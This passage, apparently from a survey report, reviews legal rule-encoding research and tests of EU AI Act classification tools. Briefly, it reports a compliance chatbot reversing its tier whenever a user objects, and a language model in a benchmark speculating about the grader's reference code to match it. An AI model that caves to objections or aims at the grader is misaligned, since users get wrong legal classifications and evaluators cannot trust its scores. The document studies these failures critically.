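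*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built around this pattern. A Catala program places each paragraph of a statute next to its code, which a programmer writes and a lawyer reviews. The paper limits its claim to law that calls for little judgement, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where the statute already more or less describes a calculation.

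Their main trial was the French family benefits system, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They compared their program with the government's online simulator and found no differences in the cases it covered. The simulator didn't handle children in the custody of social services, so they read its source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found a missing rule. The income cap on the benefits does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it to them. The mistake affected a small group, and comparing outputs had not revealed it. The OpenFisca code has since been corrected.

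Much of this law has to be written as code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how the French tax authority has to calculate each taxpayer's tax from about 3,500 pages of tax code. The program it uses is written in a language from 1990 and is fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers are working with the authority to replace it with code that they can audit and eventually prove correct.

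The same argument applies to AI Act checkers, since a dozen public ones exist whatever legal theorists think of them. *Cracking the Code* (2020), a working paper by Mohun and Roberts for the OECD, turned the argument into a programme for governments, known as *rules as code*. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) summarises the OECD's position: governments should publish an official version of their rules that computers can use, because otherwise everyone who builds software has to interpret the text again. An official encoding of the AI Act would replace a dozen private interpretations with one that critics could inspect and the Commission could correct. The Commission's own checker is the closest thing to an official encoding so far.

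### The case against

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) gives the standard account of why statutes leave room for doubt. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they don't foresee. Hart called this property of legal language *open texture*. Adding a definition helps only up to a point, because the words in the definition have open texture too.

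Hart thought that most cases fall in the settled core of a rule, and code can deal with those. In the unsettled cases, someone has to choose how the rule applies. In a traditional legal system, an official or a judge who knows the facts makes that choice. With a rule engine, a programmer may have made it years earlier, perhaps without noticing.

Philip Leith's *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986) went further, criticising the idea that a statute contains clear rules that a programmer can extract. In Leith's view, a rule's meaning comes from how lawyers, officials and courts argue about it and use it, so a program based on the text alone may be wrong even where the text looks clear. Sergot and colleagues had picked a statute too new to have any case law, which made their project much easier but left Leith's objection untested. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply,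 so anyone who encodes them today has the text and the Commission's draft guidelines but, again, no court decisions on actual systems.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is about welfare systems that were already in use. Citron argued that programmers who translate rules into code can end up changing policy without the notice, consultation or vote that a rule change would normally need. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Colorado's benefits system, which asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term found in no statute or administrative guidance. Citron's remedy was to automate precise rules and leave vaguer standards to people.

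Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the COHUBICOL project, is concerned with when a rule gets its meaning. People interpret a written rule when they apply it, and those affected can argue for a different interpretation. Software fixes the interpretation in advance. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the same project, points out that this can matter even when the software has no legal force. For example, people may treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate when it isn't. The same applies to AI Act checkers. No law gives a "not high-risk" label any effect, but the product manager relied on one to continue with the launch.

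The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Merigoux and colleagues do not try to encode vague law, Sergot and colleagues leave the user to decide whether vague terms apply, and Diver accepts that some rules-as-code projects could strengthen the rule of law. How useful code is for the AI Act depends on how much of the difficulty lies in combining the Act's conditions, which code does well, and how much lies in deciding whether each condition is met.

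### Three terms from the AI Act

An AI system that keeps a lift's doors from closing on someone is clearly a "safety component". Software that predicts when the lift needs servicing is harder to classify. It improves performance, so it counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people. A wrong prediction could leave a worn part in place. Whether that is dangerous depends on how far the mechanics rely on the software and on what other protections the lift has. A developer can add a flag called `failure_endangers_people` to the classification software, but the user then has to answer the legal question alone, and practitioners have had trouble with the term "safety component".

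"Narrow procedural task" has a settled core as well. The Act's recitals give examples, including software that detects duplicate applications or turns unstructured data into structured data. A tool that copies qualifications from CVs into a table looks like the second example. But suppose it leaves a cell blank whenever it fails to recognise a foreign degree, and the recruiter filters out rows with blank cells. The tool then affects who gets considered for the job, though an accurate description of its task would still sound like data entry. An engine could store the recitals' examples as a list, but a match would not be conclusive, as the CV tool shows, and neither would the lack of one, because the list is not exhaustive.

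The compute threshold for general-purpose models is much closer to the law that Merigoux and colleagues have in mind:

```
if training_operations > 10^25:
    return "presumed to have high-impact capabilities"
```

Even here, the engine's developer has to keep the word "presumed", since the threshold alone doesn't settle a model's status. The provider also has to work out which of its computations belong in the total, because under the recitals the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The answer makes no difference for a model far above or below the threshold.

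However, precise words and numbers don't guarantee a single answer. Coppola studied the Italian electoral law, which describes a calculation from votes to seats. One clause on distributing seats among 27 constituencies doesn't specify the order of the steps, although none of its words is obscure. Coppola programmed three readings of it and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election. Switching from the reading that officials use to a simple step-by-step one would replace four deputies with four others. The third leaves two seats empty, and the text has no rule for filling them. Coppola's program matched the official result in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled, so sloppy programming is unlikely to explain these differences.

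### How far trained coders agree

If open texture matters in practice, competent people should produce different code from the same statute. Witt and colleagues tested this with Australian copyright law. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on an encoding project, spent up to 7.5 hours a week on the task for two weeks in late 2020. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that encoding exposes interpretive choices.

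In the first week the coders each worked alone on four sections about fair dealing, the exceptions that allow uses such as research, criticism and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on a list of key terms, and then worked alone on three different sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it. To measure agreement, Witt and colleagues divided the number of terms that two coders shared by the average number of terms those coders had used, and did the same for rules. They repeated the calculation after a clean-up that standardised names and tenses and repaired faulty rules.

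| Average agreement between coders | Week 1, alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 4.27% is easy to misread because much of the disagreement was about names. A clean-up alone raised the figure to almost 40%. Cristani and colleagues warn that different coders will choose different words for the same thing, and a shared glossary deals with that. The low figures for rules also overstate the problem, because two rules can be written differently and still always give the same result. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" in one line while another uses two. The measure compares the text of the code, not its conclusions, so it can't show how often the coders would have decided a case differently.

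A few of the differences were legal, though. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term and another kept the two apart. An Australian court has considered them separately, so the second version follows the case law better. The statute also obliges a decision-maker to consider certain matters, but one of the three coders recorded those matters as plain facts. The meeting probably helped, but the second week's sections may have been easier to encode consistently, and three people are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

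Two vendors of AI Act engines who each invent a flag for "profiles people" may mean different things by it. A shared vocabulary such as VAIR could remove some of that disagreement, but the vendors would still have to work out what counts as profiling.

### What happened when lawyers joined the programmers

People often suggest putting a lawyer on the development team. Escher and colleagues tested this with 15 teams, which had up to five hours to build a web tool from a short extract of US bankruptcy law. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience.

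The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and certain student loans. Part of it is precise, since each debt needs a separate assessment and a person can have several kinds at once. The rule on student loans is vague because it allows them to be cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", and American courts use two competing tests for that.

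Even on the precise part, which should have been easy, only two of the 15 tools, one from each group of teams, gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. The participants did not notice the errors in the other 13. A pair of computer scientists read the statute as letting a fraudster escape other debts by taking out a student loan. They said this didn't seem right, but concluded that it was what the text meant.

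The law students researched the law properly, spending a median of about 31 minutes on it, compared with 7 for the computer scientists. But much of what they learned did not reach the software. When they explained their design aloud, the programmer repeated it back wrongly. Most pairs then switched to a written outline or flowchart, which could still be ambiguous or go unread. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One programmer saw an error, ran the tool again with slightly different inputs, and said it now worked, and the law student agreed to submit it.

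This result counts against the theory that clear law is safe to encode, because most teams failed on the clear part. But the 13 failures out of 15 are not an error rate for commercial products. The participants were inexperienced and had little time, and Escher and colleagues themselves compare the conditions to legal hackathons and nonprofit projects. The comparison between the groups is also very weak, since one success in six teams against one in nine can't rule out that lawyers help a good deal. The more useful finding is how the lawyers' knowledge got lost, because a vendor could have the same problem if its legal department approves a specification and never tries the finished tool.

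Showing lawyers the code may not be enough either. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law graduates a Catala program for part of the US tax code, after a short introduction, and planted a bug that reversed a comparison. After a question session, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the bug. The researchers found this encouraging for people with no programming experience. It is encouraging evidence that the code is readable, but a safety check that relied on the other five would have approved faulty code.

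### Korean small-firm status, checked against company records

All these studies needed someone to decide what the correct encoding was. Bae's November 2026 study instead compares a program with records that other people produced. The program has to determine whether a company counted as a small or medium enterprise (SME) on a given date, a question that resembles AI Act classification. In Korea, SME status brings advantages in tax, finance and public procurement.

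Listed Korean companies state in their annual reports whether they are SMEs. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, one per company per year, from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023. Bae wrote the legal rules as a program, ran it on each company's revenue, assets and industry, and compared the results with the statements. Companies reported being SMEs in about 66% of the statements, so a program that always returned "SME" would have matched that share of them.

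Since 2015, the main rule has been a revenue ceiling for each industry. A company that outgrows the ceiling normally keeps its SME status for three years. A transitional provision also let companies that had been SMEs under the older rules remain SMEs until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new ceilings. This provision is in the *addenda*, the closing provisions of an amendment, rather than in the main text of the law.

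| Version of the program | Agreement, 2015–2017 | Agreement, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings and grace period only | 83–86%, depending on the year | 87.8% |
| With the transitional provision | 89–90% | 88.9% |
| Also allowing only one grace period per company | 89–90% | 89.1% |

The transitional provision made a visible difference while it was in force but only a small one over the whole period. Outdated ceilings mattered less than one might expect. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, 3.5% of the decisions on company size changed, but their agreement with the statements barely moved, from 85.3% to 85.8%. Encoding the addenda would have been a better use of a developer's effort than updating the ceilings.

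The AI Act has transitional provisions of its own, such as the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. An engine that encoded only Article 6 and Annex III could classify such a system correctly and still give its provider a list of duties that don't yet apply.

About 11% of the statements still disagreed with the full program. From a sample of 60, Bae attributed roughly 32% of the disagreement to missing information about whether a company belonged to a larger group, and 27% to grace periods that companies had used up before the data began. Most of the disagreement seems to come from missing facts rather than misread law, though Bae made this assessment without ownership records. Agreement was only 76.8% among companies within 20% of their revenue ceiling.

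#### A test of a disputed reading

The transitional provision also contains a sentence with two plausible readings. The sentence denies the ordinary grace period to the companies the provision protects, but does not make clear for how long. On one reading, the exclusion ended in March 2018, so a company that was still too large would then start a three-year grace period. On the other, which Bae adopted, the company got no grace period and lost its status at once. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on the point.

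The two readings give different results in 189 cases, involving 78 companies. The companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 cases and the other reading in 59. Fifty-one companies mostly matched Bae's reading, 26 mostly matched the other, and one was evenly split.

These statements are the companies' own assessments, and auditors don't check them as part of the financial statements. A company could have misunderstood the law or copied last year's sentence. Bae replies that giving up SME status costs a company money, so a company that says it is no longer an SME has probably thought about it. Nearly all the companies that still called themselves SMEs had repeated, word for word, the sentence they used while the transitional provision protected them. The 130-to-59 split is therefore somewhat better evidence than the raw count alone.

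The evidence is still fragile. Bae used software to extract the answers from the reports, and the two readings were almost evenly split before an audit corrected the software's errors. Bae is not a lawyer, although a practising lawyer who reviewed the provision preferred the same reading. Even a perfect record of what companies did would show only how they understood the provision, and a Korean court could still decide that most of them were wrong.

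#### Where a threshold rule cannot follow

A case in Bae's appendix is closer to the vague parts of the AI Act. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to be entitled to offer them, and insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast that it will meet the minimum if they have justified, substantial doubts. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the threshold that were entitled anyway rose from 34% to 64%. No rule based on the threshold alone can reproduce that, since the outcome depends on how insurers judged each forecast. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring open texture, though the decisions also reflect changes in the rules for applying the standard.

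### Why a program scores well against its author's reading

An *answer key* is the set of classifications treated as correct when scoring a tool. Developers usually write it themselves or ask a colleague who reads the law the same way. If a developer wrongly believes that recruitment software is high-risk only when it makes automated decisions, the answer key will contain the same mistake, and the program will get full marks for reproducing it. An *independent* answer key comes from someone who did not know or use the developer's reading, such as the Korean companies.

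A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the author's reading matches the independent key, and *q* the share in which a new program matches the author's reading. When there are only two possible results, the new program agrees with the key if both comparisons match or if neither does. If the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated, its expected agreement with the key is

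*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

In Bae's study, *p* is 0.891. A perfect copy of Bae's rule, with *q* = 1, would score 100% against the rule and 89.1% against the companies' statements. By the same formula, each percentage point that a program gains against the rule adds only 2*p* − 1, or about 0.78, points against the companies' statements.

Bae could check this because four language models had also written versions of the program, working from different selections of the law. With Bae's selection of provisions, the programs written by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's rule in 98.9% of cases and with the companies in 89.0%. With no legal text, they scored 93.9% and 86.6%. Supplying the law therefore seemed to raise agreement with Bae's rule by 5.0 points and agreement with the companies by 2.4. The formula predicts a gain of 3.9 points in agreement with the companies, so part of the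 5.0-point gain came from matching Bae's reading more closely in cases where the companies disagreed with it.

This analysis was exploratory, and one of the four models, GPT-OSS 120B, did not follow the pattern. In the comparison Bae had planned in advance, neither Bae's selection of provisions nor a fixed list of articles came out ahead across the four models. The general point doesn't depend on these results, since the arithmetic holds for any program graded against a reading that may be wrong.

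An independent answer key also has to stay hidden from the models being tested. Bae discarded a first round of results after finding names of evaluation files in 33 of its 78 logs. Even with better isolation, one model's answer to the German task included speculation about the benchmark author's reference code. A program written from such guesses is an attempt to match the grader, and it may or may not get the law right.

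Self-grading is tempting because encoding law by hand is slow. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They had language models encode part of an Australian telecoms code and checked the results with six questions, such as whether the rules cover the whole passage. These checks catch real errors, such as a set of rules that listed when a company may close a customer's complaint but left out the general ban on closing it. But the checkers rely on their own reading of the passage, and if they misread it, they could reject a faithful encoding. The accuracy figures for Laabs's engine have the same weakness, because one engineer wrote the answer key.

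### What carries over to AI Act engines

None of these experiments encodes the AI Act, so their percentages don't show how well an AI Act engine would perform. Such an engine could do better than the bankruptcy tools, because its developers have months to build it and can hire specialists. It could also do worse than the Korean program, because it depends on the user's description of a system's purpose, whereas the Korean program mostly compares numbers with upper limits.

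The kinds of failure are more likely to carry over to other statutes. Developers can leave out a transitional provision, lawyers can approve a design without ever testing the software, and two teams can give the same flag different meanings. A vendor can check for these problems cheaply. It could have two people encode Article 6 separately, run both versions on the same few hundred system descriptions, and ask a lawyer about every case where the tiers differ. This would be better than comparing the text of the code, as the copyright experiment did, because it finds only the differences that affect someone's duties. It would miss any mistake that both people made.

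Finding shared mistakes requires an independent answer key, and nobody yet has a good one for high-risk classification. The nearest substitute is the set of examples in the Commission's draft guidelines, which the vendors did not write. But these examples are not binding, and a vendor that has built them into its rules can no longer use them as a fair test.

A larger record should start to grow after December 2027, when providers who rely on the Article 6(3) derogation will have to register their systems. Like the Korean statements, those entries would record how the people subject to the law applied it to themselves. But the incentives are opposite, because a Korean company gives up benefits by stating that it is not an SME, whereas a provider avoids most of the Act's duties by registering a system as exempt. The register would also omit providers who decided, rightly or wrongly, that their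 system was not an Annex III use. Decisions by national authorities and courts would make a better answer key, once there are enough of them.

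## Tests of AI Act classification tools

Without an independent answer key, nobody can say what share of AI systems a checker puts in the wrong tier. Researchers have instead measured things such as which parts of the Act the tools cover, where users get stuck, and how often language models reproduce labels that someone else chose. These tests have found faults, but only one compared classification with and without a tool, and it had 16 participants.

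### Twelve public checkers

Tao and colleagues published the broadest test in September 2026. A year earlier, they had searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, as a software developer might, and found 45 tools. They kept 12, leaving out tools that were closed to the public, little used, purely informational or built on early drafts of the Act. Six of the 12 were branching questionnaires, two were fixed questionnaires, two were chatbots and two were technical analysis tools.

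They then wrote six cases, one for each main branch of the Act, and ran each case through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

| Case | Branch of the Act |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Prohibited |
| CV screening for recruitment | High-risk |
| Online shop's chatbot | Transparency duties |
| General-purpose model sold through an API | General-purpose AI |
| Email spam filter | Minimal risk |
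| Model used only for research | Outside the Act |

The researchers filled in the questionnaires themselves from prepared fact sheets, so the reports show the results that people who know both the system and the Act get. This is a much easier test than the one the product manager faced.

The study does not report how many of the 48 reports gave the right tier, so it cannot support a claim about error rates. Tao and colleagues deliberately set no definitive legal answer key, because the correct result can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. Lawyers could still score the reports, which the researchers have published, but results from six textbook cases would reveal little about hard ones.

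The study lists specific faults, the clearest of which is in a question about biometrics. Article 5 prohibits real-time remote biometric identification only when it is used for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and even then with exceptions. The TÜV Risk Navigator, one of the branching questionnaires, lists only "real-time biometric identification" and returns the result "prohibited" to anyone who selects it. A private company with such a system can continue only by selecting "none of the practices mentioned", which is a false answer to the question as worded. A rival checker from the company trail avoids the problem by specifying that the identification takes place in public places for law enforcement.

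None of the 12 tools explicitly checked the user's answers before giving a legal conclusion, so presumably none would warn a user who says they rank job applicants but do not profile them.

One of the chatbots, a custom version of ChatGPT called EU AI Act Insight, wrongly classified a system as prohibited and then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In another trial, the same prompt produced the answer "prohibited" when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and "high-risk", the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5.

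In the first of these examples, the objection improved the answer because the user happened to be right. But a provider hoping for a lower tier also has a reason to object to a correct "high-risk" result, and a chatbot that gives way to any objection would then classify the system too low. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

#### How the reports are worded

Tao and colleagues also measured hedging in the reports. They took a list of 213 words and phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "may", and calculated the share of sentences in each report that contained at least one. The share averaged 65% across the 48 reports, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text.

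Scientific papers and compliance reports have different purposes, so the gap is only a rough guide. The list also includes conjunctions, so a sentence may count as hedged just because it states a legal condition. Some hedging is also appropriate, because a checker doesn't have all the facts.

Reports on the spam filter contained more hedging than those on CV screening (an average of 0.73 against 0.49), even though the spam filter is about as clear a case as the Act offers. Every sentence in the spam filter reports from the European Commission's own checker contained a hedge. If reports contain at least as much hedging about easy cases as about hard ones, readers can't tell from the wording which results need a lawyer.

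Firm wording doesn't guarantee quality either. The TÜV tool had the lowest hedging rate of the eight, at 0.34, but it is also the tool with the faulty biometric question.

### Classification and duties

A tier matters only because of the duties that come with it, but the tools cover tiers and duties very unevenly. Tao and colleagues recorded which of the 12 tools covered each of 18 articles of the Act in their questions or results.

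| Provisions | Tools covering them, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5), high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Transparency duties (Article 50), systemic-risk classification of models (Article 51) | 9 each |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| General duties of providers (Article 16) | 6 |
| General duties of deployers (Article 26) | 5 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
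| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27), registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

All the questionnaires and chatbots cover Articles 5 and 6. The two technical analysis tools are the only ones that don't, and they don't try to classify systems. None of the six branching questionnaires covers Articles 9 to 15, apart from limited references in connection with other duties.

This is partly a matter of design. A developer can turn a list of prohibited uses into a few questions, but no short form can establish whether a company's training data is good enough or its human oversight works. Someone has to look at documents, logs and test results. A tool offered only to classify systems hasn't failed if it stops after showing "high-risk".

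Users who treat the classification as the whole assessment can miss legal duties. For example, a provider who relies on the Article 6(3) derogation has to register the system, but only three tools in the table cover registration: the Future of Life Institute's checker, the Commission's checker and the EU AI Act Insight chatbot. Users of the other questionnaires could correctly learn that their system is exempt and never find out that they still have to register it.

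Even the low counts for Articles 9 to 15 overstate the tools' coverage. The two chatbots count as covering these articles partly because they can discuss them if a user brings them up, but a user who has never heard of Article 12 is unlikely to ask about it. ARQNXS, the only questionnaire that covers most of these articles, calculates a compliance score from the user's own answers.

It is also often unclear who must carry out the duties, because only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that state the user's role. A report that doesn't state the role can list work the reader cannot do, such as writing technical documentation for another company's product, and omit the reader's own duties.

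The reports are also better at naming duties than at explaining how to carry them out. In the 48 reports, Tao and colleagues found 220 sentences with words like "must", "should" or "need". Of these, 168 were not instructions that the reader could follow. Most of the 168 stated an obligation, such as meeting the transparency rules in Article 50. These statements help in working out which law applies, but a small company without a lawyer would still have little idea how to comply.

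Other projects cover the Act's duties but not classification. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can judge an AI system's compliance with five articles, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes a toolkit for the duties that apply to high-risk systems. In 2024, its developers tested whether three executives of a small AI company, 17 employees of a telecommunications company and 54 practitioners on a master's programme could navigate it and fit it into their work. A company that wrongly concludes its system isn't high-risk would have no reason to use either kind of tool.

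### What happens when people use a checker

The law firm ZwillGen tried the Commission's checker and reviewed it in *The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025). It liked the clear steps and the links to the relevant articles. But users must state whether they are a provider or a deployer, and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system. The firm's clients need the most help with these questions.

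The checker's test for whether something is an AI system was another weak point. Users see five elements of the legal definition and apparently have to tick all five. When the tester ticked only three, the checker concluded that the Act did not apply. The explanatory pop-ups mostly repeat the official text, so they don't help a user who is unsure how much autonomy a system needs to meet the definition. One such user might tick the box to be safe, while another might leave it empty and be told that the Act does not apply. ZwillGen recommends the checker as a starting point but advises against using it to make the decision. This is one firm's impression of a beta version, but the firm's lawyers had trouble with the questions that later results depend on.

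Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested their own eleven-question tool with a larger group, 78 employees of a global company. Two legal experts had checked the tool's logic.

In the first phase, 11 people shared their screens and classified a real AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. Ten of them later answered a survey. Half agreed that they had felt confident using the tool on their own, and a quarter agreed that the wording had made the questions hard to answer. The second figure is probably too low, because the researchers sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

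The observers found that people answered more confidently when they could say exactly what their system was for. Those whose product was still in development or had many functions often struggled. This suggests that some users open a checker before they have settled the system's intended purpose, which is the information the checker depends on most.

Knowing a related law could also mislead people. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who has worked with the term for years may apply the wrong definition without noticing. A form would have to warn these users specifically, because they are the least likely to click on a definition of a term they know.

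In the second phase, 67 people used the tool without anyone watching, while the software logged their clicks. Afterwards, 21 said they had found particular questions difficult. Nine named the same question, which was about product safety laws and outside assessments. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help.

Only six of the 67 participants (9%) opened the contact details of an expert, but in the survey afterwards, participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that experts are very valuable to the people who need them and irrelevant to everyone else. But 21 people reported difficulty, so at least 15 of those did not open the contact details. Some may have solved the problem with an example. Others may have guessed, and the researchers warn that uncertain users sometimes continue with an answer that could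 be wrong. A vendor who relies on an "ask an expert" button as a safeguard should expect few people to press it.

The study measured behaviour and confidence, not accuracy. The observers saw several misclassifications in the first phase but gave no count, and nobody checked the 67 results of the second phase against a lawyer's view. The study concludes that the definitions and examples made classifications more consistent, but no group worked without them, so the data don't establish this. Confidence doesn't show that a classification is correct, and half of the observed group's respondents did not report feeling confident.

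### The Delft experiment

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, did measure accuracy. The team, from Delft University of Technology, wanted to help people who aren't lawyers. Part of their motivation was appliedAI's 2023 survey, which left the classification of 40% of 106 company systems unclear. Like that survey, the experiment used a draft of the Act, in this case the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had neither the Article 6(3) derogation nor the rules on general-purpose models.

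The 16 participants all worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each classified four AI systems using only the relevant parts of the draft, and then four different ones with a decision tree of 20 questions. The researchers rotated the eight systems so that each was classified equally often with and without the tree. Four systems were "obvious" cases taken from the draft, such as a spam filter. The other four were cases that earlier writers had described as difficult, such as software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime.

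The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, because those were the only ones where they considered the correct answer certain. That left 32 scored answers with the tree and 32 without it. The percentages in the table come from the paper, and the counts were calculated from those percentages and the rotation.

| Participants | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
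| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| No legal background | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

For people without a legal background, the improvement from 61.1% to 66.7% amounts to one more correct answer, which could be chance. The two scores also come from partly different people, because the rotation gave four of the 16 participants obvious cases in only one of the two rounds. And everyone used the tree in the second round, after practising on four systems without it. The tree may well help, but this experiment can't show that it does. More strikingly, people without legal training got about a third of the obvious cases wrong even when they used the tree.

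At least one of the four "correct" answers is also questionable. The answer key classifies a system that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk. Nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree chose "limited risk", and some of them may have been marked wrong despite reading the 2021 draft correctly. Under that draft, emotion recognition mostly carried only a transparency duty, and Hanif and colleagues themselves list it among the later changes to Annex III. The system could still have been high-risk as part of a medical device, but the one-line case description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

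The evidence on speed is better. Of the eight participants who did not know the draft, seven were faster with the tree, and the group's average fell from about 117 seconds per system to 75. Practice could explain part of this, but the eight participants who knew the draft had the same practice and all became slower. Their average rose from about 74 seconds to 132. They seem to have already had an answer in mind but still had to work through the questions. Across all 16 participants, speed did not differ significantly.

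When participants without a legal background used the tree, they agreed with each other more often on the obvious cases but less often on the difficult ones, where their agreement was no better than chance. The tree's first question, "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?", probably contributed to this. The Act lists specific practices and uses so that people don't have to answer such a question from scratch. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited.

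### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, 20 of them high-risk. A checker flags 16 of those 20 as high-risk and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80.

| | Flagged as high-risk | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Not high-risk (80) | 8 | 72 |

The checker classifies 88 of the 100 systems correctly (16 that are high-risk and 72 that are not), so a vendor could truthfully advertise 88% accuracy. But it misses four of the 20 high-risk systems, which are the ones that matter most. A tool that labelled every system "not high-risk" would be 80% accurate and miss all 20.

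Two other figures are more informative. *Recall* is the share of the high-risk systems that the tool finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Low recall means under-classification, and low precision means that the company will spend money on assessments it doesn't need. Researchers often combine the two in an *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

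The checker's F1 is about 0.73. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a weakness in one of them is harder to miss than with accuracy. But F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed high-risk systems, and a missed system is probably worse for a job applicant whom it rejects without having been tested.

The results also depend on what share of the systems are high-risk. If the same company had only 10 high-risk systems, and the checker still found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would find 8, miss 2 and wrongly flag 9. Accuracy would rise slightly, to 89%, but more than half of the flags would be wrong. A score from a test set with many high-risk systems is therefore a poor guide to precision in a company that has few.

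### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a system from a written description, so the user doesn't have to translate a product into yes/no answers. *TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues) describes such a tool from a Greek research centre. The user enters the system's domain, type, input data and intended use. The software looks up the articles of the Act that seem most relevant and gives them to a language model, which proposes a tier. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

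The tool assigned the right tier in all four scenarios the team tested. A tool that was wrong half the time would still get all four right one time in 16, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. Two of the scenarios also covered the same infrastructure system, one from the provider's side and one from the deployer's.

Even when the tool chose the correct tier, the articles it listed were less convincing. For a video game with AI-controlled characters, it correctly answered "low-risk" but listed ten articles as relevant, all of them about high-risk systems. A game developer who followed the list might start setting up a risk management system that the law doesn't require.

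The web version also limits which systems the language model can assess. Users must first complete a checklist, and they can continue only if they say that their system is neither prohibited nor high-risk. Three of the four test scenarios could not have passed this stage, so the researchers sent them directly to the software behind the web page.

#### A benchmark of generated scenarios

The same research centre later produced a much larger test. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, with separate instructions for each of four tiers. Each description is labelled with the tier specified in its instructions. A different and fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.2, then classified the descriptions with the help of retrieved articles.

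| Tier | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model classified only about 71% of the descriptions correctly, despite its high scores of 0.87 and 0.85 on the two tiers where mistakes matter most. It recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. Judging by the other figures in the table, it over-classified nearly all the rest as "limited risk".

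The scores for the top tiers are probably too high to expect in practice, because the generating model was instructed to write scenarios that clearly violate the law. One description of a prohibited system gives its type as "Subconscious influence engine" and its purpose as nudging shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A real provider would write something like "personalised in-store audio", and the classifier would have to infer the subconscious influence. The test mostly shows that a model can recognise a practice prohibited by Article 5 when the description is based on the article's own text.

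Errors in the labels may partly explain the low scores for the bottom tiers. Davvetas and colleagues define limited risk through Article 50 and Article 10. Article 50 contains the transparency duties, but Article 10 applies only to the training data of high-risk systems. They also describe limited-risk systems as operating "in or adjacent to critical domains", a test that the Act does not contain. A model that classified systems correctly under the Act would sometimes be scored as wrong against these labels.

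Some of the labels for the top tiers are doubtful too. A system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote is labelled high-risk, but the researchers accept that it could be prohibited. They say legal experts still need to validate the dataset. They present the classification test as a demonstration, and suggest that a larger model or more careful instructions would improve the results. That is likely, but a higher score against these labels would still not measure legal accuracy.

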